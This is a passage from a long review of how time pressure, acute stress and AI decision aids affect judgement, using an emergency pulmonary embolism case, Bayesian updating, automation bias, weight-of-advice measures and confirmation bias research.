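# Human-AI decision support under time pressure and stress: effects on judgement and the role of disconfirming evidence

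## What is AI decision support, and what counts as evidence against a decision?

A decision support system, or aid, is a computer system that informs, warns or advises a person who makes the final decision. Doctors, air-defence crews and intelligence analysts all use such systems, many of which now rely on machine learning. These people often have to decide within minutes, under stress, while the information is still changing. Research on how they do so draws on psychology, medicine and engineering, and much of it examines how people respond to evidence against a view they have formed themselves or accepted from the machine. How much they revise that view can determine whether they correct an early mistake in time.

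Suppose an emergency doctor's patient has collapsed, breathless and with low blood pressure. The doctor is 80% sure that the cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. A CT scan would normally settle the question. But as Moreno-Loaiza, Bandeira de Melo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Point-of-care ultrasound in hemodynamically unstable pulmonary embolism*, moving an unstable patient to the scanner may be unsafe or impractical, so early decisions rely on what staff can do at the bedside. The doctor has a few minutes to decide whether to give a clot-dissolving drug, which could save the patient if there is a clot but could cause dangerous bleeding for no benefit if there is none. An AI aid is running on the screen beside the bed.

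### Forms of aid

The simplest aid is an alarm. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* describes a hospital network in which an AI tool detects lung clots and strain on the right side of the heart and alerts a specialist team. A doctor who trusts the alarm will also take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

A risk score gives a number instead, such as a 70% chance of a clot. Doctors have long made such estimates by adding up points on the Wells and Geneva scores, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Integration of ECG and Molecular Biomarkers in Pulmonary Embolism* describes a machine-learning model, built on patients' health records, that outperformed both. A ranked list might put a clot first, a heart attack second and a collapsed lung third, so the doctor can still see the alternatives. A recommendation names a single course of action,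 such as giving the drug.

The newest form is the chat assistant, which runs on a large language model, a system trained on text. The doctor can question it and get answers in ordinary language. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the evidence that such models help doctors as mixed. In one randomised trial, access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest gain.

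Urgency also affects whether an aid is regulated as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate clinical software as a device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding FDA guidance document, excludes software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions from this exemption, on the grounds that the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA may choose not to enforce device requirements for software that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device under FDA oversight. The bedside clot aid would be a device whichever form it took.

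### Time pressure and acute stress

The doctor is short of time and probably under stress. The two are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. Time pressure means having less time for a decision than one needs or would choose to take. Acute stress is the short-term response of body and mind to a threat or demand, in which the heart speeds up, adrenaline rises and breathing quickens.

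Some researchers build stress into the definition of time pressure. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* follows Ordóñez and Benson, who call a deadline only a "time constraint" until it induces stress. Under that definition, researchers cannot ask whether time pressure does harm without stress. The paper's experiment does offer a practical way to set the amount of pressure. Earlier research had found that answering a clinical question by searching took 6.1 minutes on average, so the experimenters chose limits of 3, 6 and 9 minutes, expecting them to put people under pressure on 84%, 50% and 16% of questions.

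There is some direct evidence that time limits and stress can vary independently. Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, gave 226 American adults either 25 or 35 minutes to plan and trace as many routes on maps as they could. On a random half of the maps, a message told them to hurry. People with 25 minutes finished fewer routes than people with 35, but did not report significantly more stress. The messages did not change the time limit, but they raised reported stress by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale and shortened planning by about 12%.

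The result for the messages is firmer than the result for the deadline. Every participant saw both urgent and non-urgent maps, but each had only one time limit, which makes the deadline comparison less precise. The estimated effect of the shorter limit was 3.9 points of extra stress with a standard error of 3.0, so a real effect of several points can't be ruled out. Participants also had very little at stake, since they traced routes at home for five cents a map.

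Research on the causes of stress supports the same conclusion. *Assessment of the human response to acute mental stress* cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in which four features of a task triggered especially strong responses in the stress hormone cortisol: judgement by other people, novelty, lack of control, and a performance with something to gain or lose. A deadline is not one of these features, although the emergency doctor may well face all four.

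Adrenaline acts almost at once, but cortisol peaks 15 to 30 minutes after the stress reaction begins, according to *Salivary alpha-amylase over cortisol ratio as a longitudinal indicator of work stress*. A doctor who decides within five minutes does so before cortisol peaks, and the peak may come during the next, unhurried consultation.

### What contrary evidence should do to a belief

While the doctor is deciding whether to give the drug, a colleague finishes an ultrasound of the patient's heart, lungs and leg veins and finds no sign of a clot. How much should this lower the doctor's confidence?

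Disconfirming evidence, or contrary evidence, is information that is more likely if the favoured view is false than if it is true. The clean ultrasound qualifies because clean results are more common in patients without clots. Disconfirming evidence does not have to be decisive, and some patients with a clot will have a clean result. A finding's diagnosticity is how strongly it separates one explanation from another. The likelihood ratio measures this. Here, it is the probability of the finding if there is a clot, divided by its probability if there is none.

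Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that fixes how much a belief should change in the light of evidence, is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A belief of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, because four such patients have a clot for every one who doesn't. Suppose a clean ultrasound is eight times more likely in a patient without a clot than in a patient with one. The likelihood ratio is 1/8, and multiplying the odds by it gives 4 × 1/8 = 1/2. Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one in three, so the doctor's belief should drop from 80% to about 33%.

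Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 100 patients like this one, 80 have a clot and 20 do not. If the ultrasound is clean for 10% of patients with a clot and 80% of patients without one, 8 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 will have clean results. So 8 of the 24 patients with clean results, or a third, have a clot.

Now suppose the doctor treats the clean result as only twice as likely without a clot as with one. The odds become 4 × 1/2 = 2, or 2 to 1, so the doctor's belief in a clot falls only to 67%. The doctor has moved in the right direction and may feel open-minded. But if the drug is worth its risks only when a clot is more likely than not, the doctor will give it when the evidence no longer supports doing so. Discounting means responding to contrary evidence but giving it less weight than it deserves, which here produces the gap between 67% and 33%.

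The factor of eight is close to what real bedside tests achieve. *Diagnostic accuracy of multi-organ point-of-care ultrasound for pulmonary embolism* pooled four studies with 594 critically ill patients. The ultrasound detected 90% of clots (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 69% of patients who had none (its specificity). A clean result is therefore about seven times likelier in patients without a clot (69%) than in patients with one (10%). It would lower the doctor's estimate of the chance of a clot from 80% to about 37%. A positive result is only about three times likelier with a clot than without, and would raise the estimate from 80% to about 92%. For this doctor and this test, the clean result, which counts against the doctor's diagnosis, is more informative. The exact figures could change, since they come from only four studies.

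A doctor who stops at 67% has not always made a mistake. If the colleague is new to ultrasound, or the patient's build made the images poor, the result may have been only twice as likely without a clot as with one. We can call a response discounting only if we know the true likelihood ratio. Experimenters can set it in advance, but investigators of a real emergency can usually only estimate it afterwards. The multiplication also assumes that the evidence is new. If the doctor had seen the ultrasound before arriving at 80%, applying the ratio would count it twice.

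### The biases and errors

Several habits of mind can leave the doctor at 67%, and researchers name them separately because they have different causes.

Confirmation bias is seeking, noticing or weighing evidence in a way that favours a view one already holds. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it in medicine as clinicians giving too much weight to evidence for their presumed diagnosis and ignoring evidence against it. The bias can act before any evidence arrives, as when a doctor who suspects a clot orders only the tests likely to show one.

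Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first figure or opinion received. The anchor can be the doctor's own estimate of 80%, or a risk score the doctor read on screen before examining the patient. In the second case, the order in which the hospital's software displays information has shaped the judgement.

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. The FDA divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The doctor makes an error of commission by giving the drug when the aid wrongly recommends it. If the patient has a clot but the doctor never considers one because the alarm stays quiet, that is an error of omission.

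*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds of error in an experiment where people worked through prescribing scenarios with or without computer alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who had no system, apparently because they checked less carefully than they would have alone.

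The FDA defines automation bias as a propensity to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, uses a broader definition, "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which also covers a doctor who copies correct advice without thinking. This habit does no harm until the advice is wrong, when the doctor has no protection against the error. The FDA also states without qualification that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, but it cites only one conference paper from 2004, and later experiments have found evidence both for and against this claim.

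Reliance means following the aid. It becomes overreliance when the aid is wrong and the person could have detected the error. If a doctor had no way to detect it, calling their decision overreliance would be unfair.

### The AI as contrary evidence, and evidence against the AI

Two quite different situations go by the name of contrary evidence in this field.

In one case, the doctor believes there is a clot and the aid reports that there is none. The aid's report is itself the contrary evidence, and it has a likelihood ratio like any other finding. If the aid reports "no clot" for 80% of patients without a clot and 20% of patients with one, that report is four times as likely when there is no clot, and it should lower the doctor's estimate of the probability of a clot from 80% to 50%. The report should change the estimate only to the extent that the aid draws on something the doctor has not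 already taken into account.

In the other situation, the aid advises that there is a clot, the doctor accepts this, and the clean ultrasound comes in afterwards. The contrary evidence now comes from outside the aid and counts against its advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* refers to this situation when it describes commission errors as following incorrect AI advice "despite possessing contradictory clinical information".

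A doctor who sticks with a diagnosis of "clot" looks the same in both cases, but has given the AI too little weight in one and possibly too much in the other. Training doctors to accept the AI's advice more readily should help when the AI is right and the doctor is wrong, but could do harm when the ultrasound is right and the AI is wrong. An experiment on one situation therefore cannot establish what would happen in the other.

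### Measuring how far advice moves a person

For the situation in which the AI contradicts the person, researchers have a standard measure, the weight of advice. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice, ask for a final estimate, and calculate:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If the doctor first puts the chance of a clot at 40%, the aid's estimate is 60% and the doctor settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 10/20 = 0.5, because the doctor moved half the distance to the aid's estimate. A value of 0 means the advice didn't change the person's estimate, and 1 means the person adopted the aid's estimate.

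The first estimate is essential because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, a final answer close to the machine's can come from a large change of mind or from hardly any. If the advice is 60, a person who moves from 40 to 58 gives it a weight of 0.9, while a person who moves from 57 to 58 gives it a weight of about 0.33.

No single weight of advice is correct. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who weights each source by its perceived precision, meaning how closely the person thinks its estimates cluster around the truth. If *r* is the perceived precision of the advice relative to that of the person's own first belief, the model implies a weight of advice of *r*/(1 + *r*). Someone who thinks the advice is as precise as their own first belief should therefore move halfway towards it, and someone who thinks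 it is three times as precise should move three quarters of the way. In practice, people often move less than halfway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which applied such measures to pathologists working with an AI, cites an average of about 0.3 from general research on advice, and about 0.54 for family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI help.

The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero. When the two are close, small changes in the final answer produce extreme scores. For example, with a first estimate of 59 and advice of 60, a final answer of 62 scores 3. Scores can also fall below 0 if a person moves away from the advice, or above 1 if a person overshoots it. Researchers often cut such scores back to 0 or 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect.

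A normalised variant always stays between 0 and 1. It uses distances without their direction:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The drawback is that it no longer distinguishes moves towards the advice from moves away from it. The table shows a few cases.

| First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
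| 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 60 | 80 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 59 | 60 | 62 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 60 | 65 | undefined | 0.5 |

The person in the second row reacted against the advice, but the normalised score makes it look as though they accepted a quarter of it. The person in the last row fully agreed with the aid at first and then moved away from its advice, but still scores 0.5.

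Researchers can avoid some of this by fitting a regression, a statistical model that uses many cases together to estimate how much the first estimate and the advice each contribute to the final one. Rosbach and colleagues consider this generally preferable. But when the person and the machine work from the same information, as when a doctor and a decision aid both use the same patient's chart, their estimates rise and fall together, which makes their influence hard to separate.

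None of these measures shows whether the advice was good. A weight of 0.9 reflects excellent judgement if the aid was right and the doctor was wrong, but overreliance if the aid was wrong and the patient's chart showed it. The measures also capture only how far the doctor moved towards or away from the AI's advice. To study how the doctor responds to the clean ultrasound that contradicts the aid, an experimenter has to ask for the doctor's belief before and after the result and compare the change with the one the likelihood ratio implies.

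## What do time pressure and stress do to judgement?

### Stopping sooner

A deadline forces people to decide on less evidence. Psychologists describe the resulting trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift diffusion model, which treats a choice between two options as a running total of evidence. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) explains the model's parts. The total starts between two thresholds, one for each option. New information and random noise move it up or down, and the person chooses an option when the total reaches its threshold. The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct threshold, and it is higher when the evidence is clear. The gap between the thresholds represents caution. A wide gap makes decisions slower, but noise rarely carries the total to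 the wrong threshold. If the total starts nearer to one threshold, the person is biased towards that option because it needs less evidence.

Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, cite a large body of research in which time pressure brought the decision thresholds closer together but left the drift rate unchanged. Hurried people therefore take in evidence as fast as before but stop sooner.

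This matters most for someone who already has a first impression. Suppose the emergency doctor normally acts when 73% sure, either that there is a clot or that there isn't, and under a deadline settles for 62%. If we measure evidence as the natural logarithm of the odds, these levels put the thresholds 2 units and 1 unit apart, the gaps that Chen and Krajbich used in their simulations. One version of those simulations also included a starting bias of 0.25 units. For the doctor, that would mean leaning slightly towards a clot at the outset, at 56%. If the patient has no clot, the chance that the doctor wrongly decides there is one is:

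(e^z − 1) / (e^a − 1)

Here *a* is the gap, *z* is the distance from the "no clot" threshold to the starting point, and e is about 2.718. For the wide gap, *a* = 2 and *z* = 1.25, and for the narrow gap, *a* = 1 and *z* = 0.75. A similar formula covers patients who have a clot.

| Doctor's starting belief in a clot | Patient | Wrong decisions, wide gap | Wrong decisions, narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|
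| 50% | with or without a clot | 27% | 38% |
| 56% | without a clot | 39% | 65% |
| 56% | with a clot | 17% | 17% |

For the doctor who leans towards a clot, the deadline adds errors only among patients without one, for whom the first impression was wrong. This doctor's estimated chance of a clot starts at 56%. Under the deadline, it needs to rise only to 62% for the doctor to give the drug, but must fall to 38% for the doctor to withhold it.

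The size of the effect depends on the doctor's initial bias staying the same as the thresholds move closer together. If the bias shrank in proportion to the distance between the thresholds, the error rate for patients without a clot would rise from 39% to 51%, about the same increase as for an unbiased doctor.

Chen and Krajbich's experiment suggests that time pressure strengthens people's existing leanings. They asked 102 people to make 200 choices about sharing money with a stranger, some within two seconds and others only after a ten-second wait. When hurried, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. If people had no starting bias, hurrying should have moved everyone closer to choosing each option half the time. But sharing money has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the stronger leanings caused mistakes.

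In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) asked 40 students whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, a task with right answers. The average time limit ranged from 10 seconds a pair to 2, and a dial showed the students whether they were keeping up. Tighter limits reduced accuracy both in the group whose limits shrank during the session and in the group whose limits grew, so tiredness alone cannot explain the drop. The students were rarely short of time, though. They fell behind schedule on about 0.5% of trials, and even the slowest averaged no more than 4 seconds a pair when they had 10. Feeling rushed may have caused some of the errors. As the session went on, students also became more willing to accept two faces as the same person, but this happened in both groups, so repetition is a more likely cause than time pressure.

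The drift diffusion model can only be an analogy for decisions in most emergencies. According to *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information*, researchers typically apply it to very fast choices between two options. A doctor in an emergency may have several minutes and more than two options. The evidence comes in a few large pieces, such as an ultrasound result, and some of it comes only if the doctor asks for it.

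### Memory and attention under stress

To study stress, researchers first have to cause it. In the Trier Social Stress Test, participants give a speech in a mock job interview and then do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. In the cold pressor test, they hold one hand in cold water for up to three minutes, and in some versions an experimenter watches and films them.

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Stress impaired working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind, by 0.20 standard deviations (*g*), which would put the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group. The impairment was 0.30 when the task put a heavy load on memory and close to zero when it did not. A doctor tracking three possible diagnoses and a falling blood pressure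 is probably closer to the heavy-load case.

Stress also impaired cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch to a new rule or way of thinking, by 0.30. In a typical test, participants sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, and have to notice that the old rule no longer works. This resembles giving up a diagnosis, but the estimate comes from only six studies with 280 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58. Card sorting also can't show whether urgency changes how people weigh evidence against their own view.

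The best-known account of stress and attention is the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook's 1959 proposal that arousal narrows the range of cues people use. More recent theories add that stress directs attention towards whatever is causing it. Shields and colleagues found that stressed people were worse at ignoring distractions, by 0.21, whereas they should have been better at it if stress simply narrowed attention to the task. Stressed people were also better at holding back a habitual response, by 0.30. Shields and colleagues conclude that stress makes people react more to whatever stands out while giving them more control over their actions. On this view, a loud monitor could draw a doctor's attention away from a swollen leg, even if the leg is the better clue to a clot.

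Cortisol does not seem to account for these effects either. The size of a person's cortisol response did not predict how much stress impaired their memory, and giving people cortisol directly produced different results. Stress may therefore still affect a doctor who decides within five minutes, before cortisol peaks.

### Choosing before seeing all the options

Stress can also cut short the search for options when there is no deadline. In one experiment, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit, under stress they could control, stress they could not control, or no stress. Both stressed groups were more likely than the unstressed group to answer before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Control over the source of stress made no difference. How students searched was related to whether they found the correct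 answer, so the shortcuts probably made their answers less accurate.

In 1977, Irving Janis and Leon Mann put forward a broader theory, arguing that people search for and weigh information best under moderate stress. With too little stress they don't bother, and with too much they become hypervigilant, searching frantically and without order and seizing on a hasty solution. The evidence for this pattern is weak. *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986) surveyed executives from 263 manufacturing companies about decisions to open or expand plants. Of four measures of careful information processing, only the number of alternatives considered followed the predicted pattern, and only weakly. Such decisions are rarely emergencies, so the survey is a poor test of the theory at high stress. But a later experiment, on a task designed to resemble real working conditions, found that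 people who used a hypervigilant strategy did better than people who worked through the options carefully. The researchers argued that a quick, unsystematic search can be sensible when there is no time for a careful one.

Organisations may narrow their search as well. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threat in similar ways, by taking in information from fewer sources, passing control to fewer people higher up, and falling back on their most familiar response. In a hospital, this might mean that a senior doctor takes over every decision during an influx of patients, and a nurse who has noticed something odd has no one to tell. The familiar response works well against a familiar threat but can make matters worse in a new kind of crisis.

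Staw and colleagues based their argument on earlier research, much of it on individuals under stress, and collected no new data. More than forty years later, DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still call for research into which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. Rigidity may also be avoidable. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) points to crew resource management, training that began in aviation and teaches crews to share information and speak up.

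### Risk-taking

It is much less clear whether stress makes people take more risks. Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, list 16 earlier experiments with methods similar to their own. Five found no effect, five found more risk-taking (in some cases only among certain participants), and three found less. The other three found effects in both directions, depending on the timing, the participant's sex or the type of gamble.

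Random mistakes may explain some of this disagreement. In a common test, people work down a list of choices between a safer lottery that stays the same and a riskier one that improves with each choice. Someone with consistent preferences switches to the riskier lottery once and stays there. A person who switches back by mistake makes more safe choices and so looks more cautious than they are. If stress causes such mistakes, it can appear to change people's willingness to take risks when it has only made them less accurate. Only 2 of the 16 experiments took this into account.

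Parslow and Rose separated slips from preferences in an experiment with 194 people that used a group version of the Trier test to induce stress. They found no overall change in attitudes to risk. The experiment was large enough to detect a shift of about half a standard deviation but could have missed a smaller one, although a further statistical analysis favoured no change. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) came to the same conclusion in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, which used cold water as the stressor and had 120 participants.

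Results on patience are similar. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pooled experiments on whether stress makes people prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The estimated shift was 0.18 standard deviations towards the earlier reward, with a confidence interval from 0.57 towards the earlier reward to 0.20 towards the later one. Despite the paper's title, this does not rule out a moderate effect.

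Time pressure has produced equally mixed results. Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, had 38 students choose repeatedly between a small and a large bet, each with an even chance of winning or losing. The students chose the large bet more often with one second to decide than with two or three. But the large bet was worth less than a dollar, and Lin and Jia cite earlier work in which time pressure made people more cautious. Fear seems to have a more consistent effect. A pooled analysis of 68 samples with 9,544 people linked fear and anxiety to less risk-taking, with a correlation of 0.22. Fear might lead a doctor to withhold the clot-dissolving drug, and hurry might lead one to give it too readily, but research on stress alone gives little basis for predicting either.

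### From the laboratory to the emergency

Laboratory studies of stress could understate the harm a real emergency does to judgement. Shields and colleagues graded stressors from 0 to 4, giving the Trier test a 3 and reserving 4 for experiences such as an hour as a mock prisoner of war. Each step up the scale was associated with a further loss of 0.13 in working memory. A doctor who believes a patient is about to die may well be under more strain than someone giving a speech to strangers.

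Laboratory experiments may also overstate the harm, because the speech or the cold water is unrelated to the decision that follows. In Parslow and Rose's experiment, the decision came 35 minutes after the stress began. A participant who is still thinking about the interview has less attention for the lottery. In an emergency, the patient is both the source of the stress and the subject of the decision, so thinking about the patient does not distract from the decision.

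Experience could matter too. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a challenge state, in which people find a situation demanding but believe they can cope, from a threat state, in which the demands seem too great. A pooled analysis of 62 studies found that people perform somewhat better in a challenge state. An experienced doctor is more likely than a novice to believe they can cope with a collapsing patient, but participants in most of these experiments had no particular expertise in the tasks they were given.

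### How experts decide quickly

The psychologist Gary Klein's work on experts is the main challenge to the view that pressure degrades judgement. He interviewed commanders of firefighting crews about decisions they had made at real fires, and many said they had not compared options at all. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, calls their approach recognition-primed decision making.

An expert first recognises the situation as a familiar type, which gives them a sense of what matters, what to expect next and what action usually works. They then imagine carrying out that action to see whether it would fail here. If they find a flaw, they adjust the action or turn to the next most typical one. They take the first option that would work, without searching for the best one.

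A doctor might recognise a clot from the patient's breathlessness, low blood pressure and swollen leg, and think at once of the clot-dissolving drug. The doctor then imagines the next hour, remembers that the patient had surgery last week and could bleed badly, and so considers removing the clot through a catheter instead. The doctor does this without listing treatments and scoring them.

On this account, some of the faults found in the laboratory aren't faults in an expert. The stressed students answered before they had seen every option, but a fire commander whose first idea is good does the same. Experts can also notice when they are wrong, because they know what to expect from a situation they recognise, and a surprise is a sign that they have misread it. The US Navy built on this account. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, by Morrison, Kelly and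 colleagues, describes prototype displays designed to support recognition and the building of explanations.

Klein's interviews show how experienced commanders remember deciding, but not how often they were right, and people can misremember how they reached a decision. In the drift diffusion model, recognising a pattern moves the starting point much closer to one option. This saves time, but the decision is right only as often as the pattern points to the right option.

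### When to trust intuition

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of intuition, worked with Klein in 2009 to identify when such intuitions can be trusted. They agreed that two conditions must hold. The environment must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what will happen, even if not with certainty, and the person must have learned what those cues mean through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide because people can feel just as sure of an intuition formed where neither condition holds.

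An experiment by the U.S. Army Research Institute supports the emphasis on familiar conditions. Groups of soldiers assessed the danger in a scenario and then watched new information arrive, stopping the scenario whenever they wanted to change their assessment. In familiar scenarios about military operations, experienced groups were more likely to stop when the most valuable cues were present. They lost this advantage in unfamiliar medical scenarios.

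Ordinary house fires meet both conditions fairly well. Smoke and heat follow physical laws, and a commander sees within minutes whether the water is working. A fire in an unfamiliar type of building or involving unknown chemicals does not meet them well, even for the same commander.

In emergency medicine, the quality of feedback varies by task. When a doctor shocks a heart out of a dangerous rhythm, the monitor shows the result within seconds. Feedback on a suspected lung clot is much poorer. A patient sent home with a missed clot may collapse days later in another hospital, and the first doctor may never hear of it. If a patient recovers after receiving a clot-dissolving drug, the doctor may not know whether the drug was responsible.

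Air-defence crews track aircraft every day but almost never face a real attack. They can practise in simulators, where feedback is quick, but what they learn is only as reliable as the simulated attacks are realistic. Intelligence analysts who judge whether a foreign government is about to start a war are in an even worse position, because such wars are rare, each has different causes, and a government planning to attack has good reason to make the usual signs misleading.

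## Why do people discount evidence against their view?

Evidence against a first impression can be available in time and still not change a decision. People may never look for it, may see it and explain it away, or may accept it but give it too little weight. For example, suppose three doctors each suspect a blood clot. One never asks for an ultrasound, another blames the normal result on poor images, and the third accepts the result but lowers the estimated probability of a clot only from 80% to 67%. All three give the clot-dissolving drug, so an observer could not tell from their decisions alone which error each doctor made.

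### Not looking for it

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set fitted. According to *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*, 23 of the 29 got the rule wrong on their first attempt. Most had a guess such as "even numbers rising by two" and proposed only sets that matched it, such as 8, 10, 12. These sets always fitted, because the rule was any increasing sequence. A set that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 3, would also have fitted and shown them that the guess was wrong.

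Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied in 1987 that the students' strategy is often sensible. They called it positive testing, which means checking cases where one's hypothesis predicts a yes. It fails in Wason's task because the usual guess is narrower than the true rule, so everything that fits the guess also fits the rule. When a guess includes cases that the rule excludes, positive tests can expose the error, possibly faster than any other kind of test.

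Suppose 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have a clot, and a doctor's rule of thumb picks out 50 patients, of whom 25 have one. Scanning a patient the rule picked out has a 50% chance of showing no clot, which would count against the rule. Scanning one of the other 950 has a 25 in 950 chance, or less than 3%, of finding a clot the rule missed. Positive testing does harm when the doctor checks only for signs that a clot shares with other likely diagnoses. Breathlessness and low blood pressure, for example, fit both a clot and a heart attack, so finding them hardly helps the doctor tell the two apart.

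Experts do not always search for evidence in a one-sided way. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes a study in which Mendel and colleagues led psychiatrists to diagnose depression in a patient who had Alzheimer's disease. The researchers then offered 12 more pieces of information, six pointing to each diagnosis, and asked the psychiatrists which ones they wanted to see.

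| Search strategy | Share of psychiatrists | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly items supporting their diagnosis | 13% | 30% |
| Balanced | 44% | 53% |
| Mostly items against their diagnosis | 43% | 73% |

Psychiatrists who searched mainly for evidence supporting their diagnosis did worst, but all of them chose their own search strategy, and those who already had doubts may have been more likely to look for contrary evidence. Based on the figures, about 41% of all the psychiatrists finished with the wrong diagnosis. Nearly four fifths of these had searched in a balanced way or mainly for contrary evidence, so most of the errors came from people who had asked for evidence against their diagnosis and still kept that diagnosis.

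Reported rates of confirmation bias among doctors vary widely, probably mainly because researchers define it differently. In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, software that scored how pathologists worked through cases detected confirmation bias in 0.7% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 10.7% for anchoring and 32.7% for availability, the habit of favouring whatever comes easily to mind. The review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* found only two studies of confirmation bias in its field, one of which identified the bias in 55.6% of decisions to move patients up to intensive care.

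### Explaining it away

In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) gave army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked them which route the enemy would probably take and how confident they were. The analysts then received three updates, with some reports supporting their early judgement and others contradicting it, and reconsidered after each update. At the end, they rated how far each report supported or contradicted their view.

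Confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route the analyst had first chosen. Analysts usually recognised that a contrary report counted against their choice, but they gave such reports less weight than supporting ones, often treating them as neutral and sometimes as deliberate enemy deception. Tolcott later wrote, in a paper printed in Collyer (1992), *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*, that the analysts seemed to have built a model of the enemy's plan and distorted new information to fit it. In a follow-up, analysts who could choose which items to see paid more attention to contrary evidence than those who simply received reports.

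All the analysts saw the same information, which makes the rise in confidence hard to defend. The same reports can't make an attack from the north both more and less likely relative to one from the south. Both sides could reasonably become more confident if the reports ruled out a third possibility. Suppose one analyst gives the northern route 60%, a central route 30% and the southern route 10%, and another swaps the figures for north and south. Reports that rule out the central route should raise each analyst's confidence in their first choice to 86%. But this would not explain why analysts on both sides gave less weight to the reports that contradicted them.

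People can also explain evidence away by doubting its source. *Criminal investigation* (Ask, 2006) describes an experiment in which 49 criminal investigators assessed a witness in a homicide case. The witness supported the main hypothesis for some investigators and contradicted it for others. Investigators judged the statement less reliable when it contradicted the hypothesis, although the witness's background and the conditions for observing the events were the same in both versions.

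This kind of distortion can begin before people commit to a decision. Carlson and Russo gave students and 148 prospective jurors evidence about a trial. According to Newswise, 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors distorted new evidence to support whichever verdict they favoured at the time, and did so more when they were more confident in it. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) found a similar effect when people judged a single option. An early good or bad impression changed how they interpreted later information.

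### Giving it too little weight

People may barely use contrary evidence even when they notice it and don't argue with it. Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*, asked 31 people whether houses were on the market for more or less than a stated price. Participants bet up to 60 cents on each answer. They then saw an answer and bet that they believed came from another participant, but that an algorithm had generated, and could change their own bet. On average, they raised it by 7.9 cents when the partner agreed and cut it by only 3.6 cents when the partner disagreed.

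An unbiased person should have cut their bet when the partner disagreed by about as much as they raised it when the partner agreed, or slightly more. Someone who is 60% sure, and whose partner is right 60% of the time, should become 69% sure if the partner agrees and drop to 50% if the partner disagrees. Bets need not follow probabilities exactly, but Kappes and colleagues ran simulations in which an unbiased rule did not produce the pattern they observed.

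The size of the partner's bet, which showed the partner's confidence, influenced participants only when the two agreed. A confident objection had no detectably greater effect than a hesitant one. Participants remembered the partner's answers and bets equally well whether they agreed or disagreed, so they had evidently noticed the disagreement.

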